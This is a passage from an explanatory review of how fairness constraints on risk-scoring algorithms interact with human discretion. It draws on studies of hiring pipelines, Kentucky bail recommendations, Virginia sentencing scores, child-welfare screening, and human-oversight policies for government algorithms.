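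So far this fits the model, but participants with pooled averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. The model assumes that participants expect a woman to score lower than an otherwise similar man, and these participants did not. According to Gillis and colleagues, they misunderstood how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender, which mattered because fewer of the women in the pool had a four-year degree. For these similar profiles, gender-specific averages made the guesses more accurate but widened the difference between men and women, because the women had in fact done better.

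The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the practical warning, that hiding gender from an algorithm can leave human errors uncorrected, than for the theory behind it. The 2023 version labels the experiment "preliminary and incomplete". Gillis (2025), in a talk also called *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, described it as confirming that excluding protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. The task was also simpler than most official decisions. Participants gave a number, whereas a caseworker must choose yes or no. They also saw a plain average, while many offices use a complex model that staff may not understand well enough to learn from.

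Kleinberg and colleagues give a different reason not to hide group membership that applies even when the decision-maker is unbiased. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only an algorithm that uses race as an input can detect that these students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. This correction may be illegal because it treats applicants differently by race. Gillis and colleagues also cite evidence from hiring, where hiding applicants' criminal records from employers increased racial discrimination in callbacks.

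One response is to design the algorithm around the human's final decision. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) proposes a decision aid that gives officials, such as those who allocate housing vouchers, concrete suggestions for changing how they decide. The aid succeeds if it reduces disparities in the resulting outcomes, whether or not its predictions look fair.

### Fair stages that combine unfairly

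Composition can cause unfairness even if everyone has accurate beliefs and nobody substitutes anything. The simplest case is arithmetic. Guidelines that the EEOC (2024), the US agency for employment discrimination, has published since 1978 include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer has 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants and two stages of selection:

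| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 3,400 of 10,000 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Second stage | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 1,445 of 3,400 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Both stages | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 1,445 of 10,000 (14.5%) | 0.72 |

A process can fail the four-fifths rule even when every stage passes it, because each stage selects from the people who passed the previous one, so the selection-rate ratios multiply. To reach 0.80 overall, two stages with equal ratios would each need about 0.89, and three would each need about 0.93. A later stage can also offset an earlier one, since a ratio of 0.70 followed by one of 1.20 gives an acceptable 0.84.

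The guidelines address this problem by having agencies look first at the "bottom line", the result of the total selection process. If it shows no adverse impact, agencies usually leave the separate stages alone. The employer in the table would fail this test, but a company that sells software for the first stage could truthfully say that its product passes the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, though other agencies could continue to apply their own versions.

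Nobody in this example changes how they decide, so no discretion moves. But when an employer constrains one stage, the same kind of arithmetic can produce figures that look very much like displacement. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, study an algorithm that must put equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist, from which a manager then chooses. They used records of 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies to simulate what this rule would do. For jobs where women were a minority of applicants, the average share of women was:

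| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Applicants | 31% |
| Shortlist, with the equal-numbers rule | 50% |
| Finalists | 41% |

These shares imply that women on the shortlist became finalists at about 70% of the men's rate, even though the simulated manager holds men and women to the same standard. An auditor might mistakenly conclude that managers were resisting the policy and undoing it through their choices.

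The drop comes from how the algorithm builds the shortlist. To find as many women as men in a pool with fewer women, it has to go further down its ranking of the women. If the manager ranks people much as the algorithm does, the women from further down will seem weaker to the manager too. If the two rankings are unrelated, the manager doesn't have this reason to favour the men, and half of the finalists will be women. If the rankings are identical, the equal shortlist makes no difference to who gets hired. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated an average correlation of 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. It was higher in fields such as finance and engineering, where a résumé gives more information about the relevant skills. In engineering and technical jobs, only 36% of the finalists were women.

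These results come from simulations, because the companies had not imposed the rule. The estimated correlation may also be too high, because it compares two models that predict the screeners' and managers' decisions from the same résumés, while real managers also learn things in interviews that no résumé contains. Still, the theory shows that a drop in the share of women after the shortlist is poor evidence that the manager is biased. It also suggests shortlisting strong candidates whom the manager would probably overlook, which doesn't require the manager to change. In the simulations, this raised the share of women among those hired without much loss of quality.

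### When fair decisions compete

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that similar problems arise under individual fairness when several fair decision rules operate together. They assume a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different two people are for a particular task. A rule is fair if two people's chances of a good outcome never differ by more than this measure.

In one of their cases, an employer and a grocery service compete for the only advert space on a web page. Two women, Ana and Beth, are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each with a probability of 50%. Ana buys far more groceries online, so the grocery service bids for her with a probability of 80% and for Beth with a probability of 20%. Each advertiser is fair by the measure that suits its own task. But if the grocery service wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advert with a probability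 of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and Beth with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with any two nontrivial tasks and under any rule for settling ties. They also provide a fix, in which the page first picks an advertiser at random and then applies only that advertiser's rule. If it picks by tossing a coin, Ana and Beth each have a 25% chance of seeing the job advert. This method leaves the space empty more often.

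Repeated chances can also magnify a small difference. Suppose one student has a 30% chance at each college and another has a 20% chance, and this ten-point difference is fair given their qualifications. If both apply to the same four colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 76% and 59%, a difference of 17 points. With enough applications, both chances approach 100% and the difference shrinks toward zero. Dwork and Ilvento also identify some safe cases. If every student already has at least an even chance of getting in somewhere, the system stays fair when another fair college is added that gives everyone at least an even chance.

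The example of job adverts for mothers comes closest to displacement. Suppose that shops selling household goods bid heavily to advertise to new mothers. An employer notices that its job advert reaches fewer qualified women than men, and bids more for women until the numbers match. The higher bids reach more women without children, but the shops still outbid the employer for mothers. The employer now meets its fairness target for gender, but mothers still rarely see the job. The employer may be unable to detect this, because collecting data on who is a parent may be illegal. The constraint on one measure has concentrated the disadvantage in a group that the measure does not cover, even though the employer changed its bids to be fair.

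Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot safely establish whether a system is fair. Their theorems, like the earlier ones about pipelines, concern what is possible. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) applies a similar concern to hiring committees made up of language models. It measures the gap in who passes a screening committee separately from the gap in who then passes an executive committee, so researchers can see where the disadvantage arises.

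### A model adjusted on the wrong people

The model at one stage learns from cases that earlier stages let through. If those earlier stages were biased, the model can remain unfair even after developers adjust it for fairness. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this problem residual unfairness. They focus on equal opportunity, which requires that people who deserve a good outcome be equally likely to get it, whatever their group.

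Suppose groups A and B each include 100 people who would repay a loan, with credit scores spread evenly from 1 to 100. A lender has always approved members of A who score above 20, but members of B only if they score above 60. It knows whether people repaid only if it approved them. The lender now builds a model from these records and sets the cut-offs so that the model accepts 75% of the good borrowers in each group.

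| Good borrowers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 100 | 100 |
| Approved in the past, so in the data | 80 | 40 |
| Accepted by the new model, of those in the data | 60 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| New cut-off | above 40 | above 70 |
| Accepted by the new model, of the population | 60% | 30% |

The model looks perfectly fair in the lender's own data, but when it screens all applicants, a good borrower from A is still twice as likely to get a loan as one from B. The data include only members of B with excellent scores, so a cut-off that accepts three quarters of them is very high. Kallus and Zhou describe this as a difference in the benefit of the doubt. The old lender gave average-looking members of A a chance to prove themselves but gave similar members of B none.

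A filtered sample does not always have this effect. If the old lender had required a score above 60 from everyone, the new model would accept 30% of good borrowers in both groups, which is harsh but equal. The unfairness arises when the filter distorts one group's scores more than the other's. Kallus and Zhou prove that the unfairness then falls on the group that received less benefit of the doubt before. This can happen without any discretion moving, because the old lender's choices still affect new applicants through the data, even if the people who made them have left.

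Kallus and Zhou looked for the effect in records of stop, question and frisk, a New York police policy of stopping and searching people in the street. They trained a model to predict which suspects would turn out to have no weapon, and considered what would happen if the police used it to decide whom to stop. They adjusted the model so that, among people in the police records, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that, across the whole city, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment that equalised both kinds of error left a smaller range, from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

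These estimates depend on a strong assumption. Police records cover only the people officers stopped, so Kallus and Zhou used census data on the race of residents in each precinct. They assumed that, within each race and precinct, the people officers stopped were otherwise similar to everyone else. But the model's inputs include officers' reasons for suspicion, and residents in general probably give officers such reasons less often than the people they chose to stop. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

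The same method offers a partial remedy. If a lender knows the features of all its applicants, it can give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble those it usually rejected, then set the cut-offs on the reweighted data. This works only if past decisions depended only on information in the records. If loan officers also reacted to something they never wrote down, or if the safest borrowers went to another bank, the weights will be wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical tools for estimating the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when outcomes are known only for some people.

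Reweighting also needs at least a few examples of each kind of person. In the loan example, the old lender never approved a member of B with a score of 60 or below, so the data include no such borrowers to give more weight. The lender could learn how such applicants repay only by lending to some of them.

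## What do people do with a risk score they are free to override?

Most courts and agencies that use risk scores leave the final decision to a person. Even if developers constrain a model carefully, a benefits investigator can close a flagged file and a judge can jail someone with a low score. Much of the evidence on how officials use this freedom comes from sentencing and bail decisions in American courts. In a bail decision, a judge sets the conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial.

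### From a score to a recommendation

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews people soon after they arrive in jail and adds up points for such things as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. In 2011, a total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the points, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. That June, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

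Megan Stevenson first studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges substantially changed the bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Many defendants manage to pay money bail, so waiving it doesn't always free someone who would have stayed in jail. Over the next few years, the changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits.

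Stevenson measured the effect of the law as a whole. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Officers calculated the risk level in the same way before and after June 2011, and judges could already ask for it before then. If a tool influences judges only by informing them about risk, adding a recommendation based on the same level should not change their decisions. High-risk defendants received no recommendation under the law, so they could serve as a comparison group.

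The recommendation had a large effect on judges' decisions. Before the law, judges set lenient bail, meaning bail without money, in about 31% of cases. The recommendation raised the rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points on average, and by roughly 10 to 15 points across the range of scores. Albright also compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it. Before the law, those below the line were already 6.1 points more likely to get lenient bail, because they had a milder label and fewer of them had a felony record. Afterwards the difference was 13.7 points. The 7.6-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation on borderline cases, where judges otherwise set lenient bail only 16% of the time.

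The main weakness is that some judges may have ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. In that case, part of the effect would come from new information rather than from the recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had already used the level in about 81% of cases, which lowers the borderline effect from 7.6 points to 6.2. The recommendation also had an effect of 14 to 15 points on people arrested for misdemeanours with no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk without a label. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier figures are noisy, but the conclusion seems sound.

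### Someone to share the blame

A recommendation can influence judges even when it contains no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests this is because it changes the consequences they face for a mistake. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can ever know whether a person the judge jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

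In a simplified version of the model, let m be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or gets arrested again, and C the blame the judge would then face. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost to the judge of that detention. The judge asks for money if

m × C > d × D

Suppose d is 0.5, D is 10 and C is 25. The judge then requires money bail whenever m is above 20%. If a recommendation from the legislature lets the judge share the blame, C might fall to 20, which would raise the threshold to 25%. Defendants whose estimated risk is between 20% and 25% would then get lenient bail, even though the judge's estimate hasn't changed.

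Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed six people in Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Drawing on interviews, the sociologist Sino Esthappan similarly found in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) that judges used pretrial scores selectively, sometimes to justify decisions they had other reasons to make.

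Still, nobody measured blame in Kentucky. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature, or because following it saved them from having to give a reason. Bail would become more lenient under any of these explanations, so we can't tell them apart from the increase alone.

### The same score but different bail

The recommendation was identical for everyone with the same score, but it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated the two groups about equally at low and moderate scores. Afterwards, white defendants at those scores were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail.

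Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose between judges. Black and white defendants in Kentucky mostly live in different counties, and in more than half of the counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives elected judges less political cover in racially mixed places. Judges in those counties might also differ in other ways, such as experience.

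If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges overrode the recommendation.

This is close to displacement. The legislature tried to standardise decisions about most defendants, and the discretion it left to judges then affected racial disparity more than their much wider discretion had before. But the judges did not become harsher toward Black defendants, who also gained from the reform, so an auditor who compared only the average Black defendant before and after the law would have seen an improvement.

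### What Virginia's judges did about age

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. One score covered people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and the state hoped judges would use it to keep a large share of low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score influenced judges. Offenders who scored just low enough for a recommendation of an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all offenders with that recommendation avoided jail or prison.

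The score led to shorter sentences for low-risk offenders and longer ones for high-risk offenders, so total incarceration stayed about the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, even though riskier people were locked up for longer. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the reason is that judges and the designers of the score had different goals. Young people reoffend more, so youth counts heavily toward a high score. Courts also have a long tradition of treating young offenders as less to blame. The score did make judges harsher toward defendants under 23, but much less than it would have done if they had followed every recommendation:

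| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | As it happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Most of the judges probably knew that a 19-year-old was a bad risk but thought a long sentence would be unjust anyway. A researcher who measured only reoffending would count many of their overrides as errors. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict. The score was also a weak predictor. Even under ideal conditions, predictions of this kind explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

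Statewide, they found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. In the courts that responded most to the score, disparities did grow. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges there were also harsher toward them than toward white defendants with the same score. Full compliance might have widened the racial gap slightly, whereas in Kentucky it would have narrowed it. So whether overrides help or hurt a group depends on how following the recommendation would have affected that group.

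Virginia designed its risk score for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for the riskiest offenders and never to shorten anyone's, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, the same idea as reputational cover in Kentucky. There were few cases, so this is only a possibility.

### A tool that judges didn't know they had

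*Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia, found that judges varied widely in how they used risk scores and disagreed about whether the scores belonged in sentencing at all. Pennsylvania judges were much more united in their response to a tool that had been in use since July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges there, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected a decision. One interviewee phoned a supervisor during the interview because they didn't believe their county had such a tool.

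The commission had heavily constrained the tool's output. An early version showed judges a numerical score and where the defendant ranked among other offenders. After more than 100 public testimonies, most hostile and many about racial bias, the commission removed these features one by one. The final version prints "Additional Information" on a form if the person has a low or high risk of reconviction, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report, which might lead the judge to consider an alternative to prison.

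Judges in Pennsylvania already had settled habits about background reports. Some ordered them in every trial case, others almost never did, and nearly half of those interviewed found them unhelpful. The commission's own data showed no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced, so limiting the model's output seems not to have moved discretion elsewhere.

Pruss attributes the low use of the tool less to a general dislike of algorithms than to the removal of useful information, poor training during the pandemic, and differences between counties in what a background report contains. One judge did say that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but a small majority of the judges supported using risk assessment somewhere in the criminal justice system, and some preferred a more detailed tool that their county already had. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached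 agreed to talk. They were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so the true level of use may have been even lower.

### When a number changes the question

A recommendation can influence a judge without changing the judge's view of the risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tests whether a score on its own can also change how much people care about risk.

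Suppose an official estimates that a loan applicant has a 40% chance of default and rejects the application. After seeing a score, the official lowers the estimate to 25% but still rejects it. The score reduced the official's estimate of the risk, but it also seems to have made the official more cautious. To detect this, researchers need to know both people's decisions and their risk estimates. But asking the same person for both would make even people who never saw a score think about risk.

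Green and Chen avoided this problem by splitting 2,140 online participants into groups. Some decided whether to release criminal defendants or approve government loans for home improvements. Others saw the same cases but only estimated the risk. Within each group, some participants saw an algorithm's prediction, such as 30%, with no advice about what to do. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each case as a proxy for the risk the deciders perceived.

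In the loan cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. If participants had weighed risk the same way with the prediction as without it, rejections should have dropped from about 22% to 15%, but they stayed at about 23%. When participants perceived a 30% risk of default, their chance of rejecting the applicant was 9% without the prediction and 19% with it.

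In the bail cases, the prediction led participants to detain fewer of the people they saw as low risk and more of those they saw as high risk. In Green and Chen's simulations, this widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, even though detention fell for both groups.

Disagreement among participants could also explain the bail result. Those who saw no prediction probably disagreed more about how risky each defendant was, so their decisions would match the group's average estimate less closely even if they cared about risk just as much. Green and Chen report ruling out a related explanation, that the prediction merely made people more confident. The loan result is harder to explain by disagreement, because rejection became more likely at almost every level of perceived risk that occurred.

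The participants were also members of the public, and a loan officer who knows the programme exists to help poor applicants might be harder to influence. But court records couldn't show what the experiment did, because courts don't record how risky a judge thought each defendant was. Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a prediction were less likely than others to say decisions should depend on risk.

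### Most judges in one city did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether it is good that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city can override a risk score. Bail is a better test than sentencing because the law gives these judges a narrow goal, which is to release most people while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. They may not pursue other aims, such as punishing someone who refuses to admit guilt.

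Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested again. To compare the judge fairly with an algorithm, we should have the algorithm release 80 people too, choosing those with the lowest scores. Nobody can simply look up how many of those 80 would miss court or get arrested again, because the judge kept some of them in jail.

The city assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Among people below a given score, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. Angelova and colleagues measured how misconduct varied with the share of these people that judges released, and extended the trend to estimate misconduct if all of them were released. The result depends on that extrapolation, though several methods gave similar answers.

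In one study, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with an algorithm that released the same number of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people just after another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Years of experience made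 little difference, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### Screeners and advisers who knew something extra

Child-welfare workers seem to have done better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Nothing marked the wrong scores, so the screeners must have used other information about the case.

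*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) then examined four years of decisions. If screeners had always followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward would have been 20 percentage points. The actual gap was 9. Pruss recounts that the screeners narrowed it by looking at each case as a whole and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations. The result is encouraging, but a narrower gap doesn't prove that they chose the right families. The study also compared the screeners with an algorithm acting alone, which was never the county's policy, rather than with screeners' decisions before they had a score.

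College advisers are another promising case. In 2016, a randomised trial at Georgia State University assigned 520 new students to advisers with special training and an early-warning system, and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the first group. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, asked whether the advisers had contributed anything that an algorithm couldn't. The advisers had logged 5,269 meetings, about ten per student, and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as telling a student to see an instructor.

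The researchers compared students who would look alike to an algorithm because they had similar grades, test scores and family finances. If advisers use extra information from meetings to choose whom to help, then among these students, those who got a certain kind of help should have different outcomes from those who didn't. The researchers found such differences for five kinds of help, which made up about two thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes mentioned money trouble, career plans and family circumstances, which administrative records would mostly miss.

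This test can't prove expertise, because students who got useful help would do better even if advisers had chosen them at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish that help was expertly targeted. They also had no record of the risk predictions that advisers saw, so they couldn't tell when an adviser had overridden one. The programme ran at eleven institutions but had a significant positive effect only at Georgia State. The advisers there may well have been good at their jobs, but it would be unwise to expect the same everywhere.

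Private information can't fully explain the difference between these cases, because the bail judges had it too and most of them used it badly. An adviser sees the same student again and can find out whether the help worked, whereas a bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done and hears most about releases that went wrong. Incentives could also contribute, since a judge has reason to fear the one release that makes the news, while an adviser gains little from misjudging a student in either direction. Screeners fall in between, because they can check a score against the call itself but may never learn about harm in a family they didn't investigate. These explanations fit the results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm them.

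The evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they were better informed.

### Does human oversight make a flawed algorithm acceptable?

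Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they provide a false sense of security. People mostly can't notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. The policies also let agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to reject. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who failed to step in. Green would instead make agencies justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

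The bail study supports the first part of this argument. The second part is Green's worry that agencies will pass blame down to the person at the desk. In Kentucky, the judge could instead pass it up to the legislature. Either way, it becomes unclear who is responsible for the decision.

The best argument against removing the human is that doing so would not fix the algorithm. During the fault in Allegheny County, an automated system would have acted on every wrong score. A tenth of the bail judges also did better than the algorithm, which did better than most of their colleagues. This suggests giving more authority to the people who use it well, and Angelova and colleagues argue that the right oversight policy depends on the overseer's skill. An agency could measure that skill before deciding how much freedom to allow.

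Green could accept most of this, since it amounts to demanding evidence that oversight works. The remaining disagreement is about what to do without such evidence. An agency might reduce bad overrides if the algorithm is good, but if the algorithm is flawed, bad overrides are a reason not to use it. Green's argument is strongest in the second case, where the promise of human review is often the main reason the tool seems acceptable.

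Another idea is to tell overseers how the algorithm is biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 members of the public decide whether to grant parole. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and balanced so that they gave no useful information about the candidates. For each participant, the researchers measured how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group's was higher. The average gap shrank at each step, and they concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

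The different numbers of decisions make this hard to believe. A person who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often be more accurate for one group by luck, and the luck evens out over more decisions. Someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race, which was about the accuracy in all three conditions, would on average produce the gaps in the last row:

| Gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and chart (32) |
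|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, by race | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Observed, by sex | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone would therefore produce a decline of about 13 points, which matches the observed decline by sex and accounts for most of the decline by race. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but for this measure they clearly do. Agreement with the AI is less affected because it is a simple average. Participants followed 59% of the recommendations without the chart and 57% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and use a real model whose bias participants had some chance of correcting.

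## Who and what reaches the model?

Before a judge sees a risk score, other people have decided whom to arrest, whom to interview and what counts as a job. A court can debias its risk tool without changing any of these decisions. People make many of them in jails and patrol cars, where neither judges nor the public can watch.

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied the people who produce the scores. Riley interviewed 74 people connected with pretrial services, the agencies that assess and supervise defendants between arrest and trial. Of these, 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, and 48 were in Virginia, including 16 public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers, attend bail hearings and see two jails. Virginia's 35 pretrial agencies share one risk tool, one database and one state supervisor, so the software is unlikely to explain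 any differences in how officers score people.

### Twenty hours or thirty?

Virginia's pretrial tool is separate from the sentencing scores that Stevenson and Doleac studied. A pretrial officer adds up points for a list of risk factors, and the total determines a risk level. A chart then combines the risk level with the type of charge, such as a nonviolent felony or drunk driving, to produce a recommendation to release or detain. The arithmetic is fixed, but some of the factors depend on the officer's judgment.

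One factor is employment. An officer told Riley that anyone who worked 20 hours a week counted as employed, whether or not they paid tax on the income, and so did the main carer for a child or a parent. A colleague in the same office said the threshold was 30 hours and odd jobs did not count. Someone who does 25 hours of cash work a week would therefore count as employed or unemployed depending on which officer came to the jail.

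Another factor is a history of drug abuse. The state manual gives examples, such as drug convictions and past treatment, but doesn't say how far back to look. One officer relied on hard evidence, such as convictions and failed tests. An officer elsewhere relied on conversation and noted that "a while" might mean two or three years to an officer and three days to an addict.

These officers may have read the rules differently. Another officer described choosing the inputs with the result in mind. If a defendant was close to the line between two recommendations, this officer would change the entries for employment or drugs "to see where it falls". The recommendation usually stayed the same. When it changed, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the benefit and sometimes didn't. The manual is vague enough that it's hard to say whether this is discretion or evasion.

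Tools that need no interview avoid some of these problems. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, relies on criminal records. But one of its factors is a prior violent conviction, and local criminal codes don't always divide offences clearly into violent and nonviolent, so someone has to decide which offences count as violent. In one state, some counties received finished scores, others calculated them from a list of factors, and others started from raw data. The state agency had told them all to use the software's fields however made most sense to them. A pretrial manager there complained that the state would end up comparing data that weren't comparable.

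Deciding which crimes count as violent still takes discretion, but a state can decide once, write the decision down and apply it to everyone. Kentucky partly achieves this by calculating its scores in state-run call centres, which makes training and supervision easier. An officer's interpretation of "employed" is much harder to inspect because it may change from one interview to the next.

### People who never get a score

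Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers depend on jail staff to bring people to them. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff were inventing refusals to avoid arranging interviews. Other jail staff asked people whether they wanted to talk to the pretrial agency without explaining what it was for. A pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff but concluded that little could be done, partly because the sheriff's office was far from the jail. Pretrial officers can also decide that someone is too drunk or hostile to interview.

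A person who misses the interview gets no score, and judges may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant won't cooperate. A public defender told Riley that prosecutors and judges used notes about missed interviews against clients, although declining to talk to a pretrial officer doesn't show whether someone will come to court.

Even a perfectly fair score can't prevent this kind of disparity. Suppose jail staff bring 90% of group A to an interview but only 70% of group B, and judges treat everyone with a score alike:

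| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed and scored | 90% | 70% |
| Released, of those with a score | 80% | 80% |
| Released, of those without a score | 40% | 40% |
| Released, of the whole group | 76% | 68% |

An auditor with only the scored cases would find no gap. Riley doesn't report how often interviews failed to happen or whether the rate differed by race, so nobody knows how large the effect is in Virginia. A state could measure the effect by counting everyone who entered the jail, not just those who got a score.

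### Overrides with and without a record

Virginia's officers can also override the tool's recommendation before it reaches the judge. They enter their own recommendation in the state's database and justify it in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. One officer told Riley that nobody should ever override the tool. Another, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, overrode it so often that the state asked for an explanation.

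Some officers disagreed with the tool about what safety means. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, but one officer worried that a homeless person who used heroin every day would die if released. Other officers wanted to protect themselves from blame. One recommended against bond for people charged with rape, whatever the tool advised, so that if one of them was released and raped someone, the judge would have made the decision to release them. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation may have given judges cover to release people. These officers' fear of blame made the recommendation harsher, so a judge who saw it would have had less cover than the tool's original recommendation would have given. One agency responded to the same fear by printing on every report that the recommendation was automatic and didn't reflect anyone's opinion.

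Riley classifies overrides by four features. Formality is whether rules or conventions govern the behaviour, traceability is whether it leaves a record, observability is who can see it, and enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. Applied to three of the practices in Virginia, they give roughly this picture:

| | Formal override | Written remarks about the case | Adjusting an input |
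|---|---|---|---|
| Do rules govern it? | Yes | Loosely | No |
| Does it leave a record? | Yes, with a reason | Yes | Probably only the final entry |
| Can the judge see it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it break an explicit rule? | Only above 15% of cases | No | Unclear |

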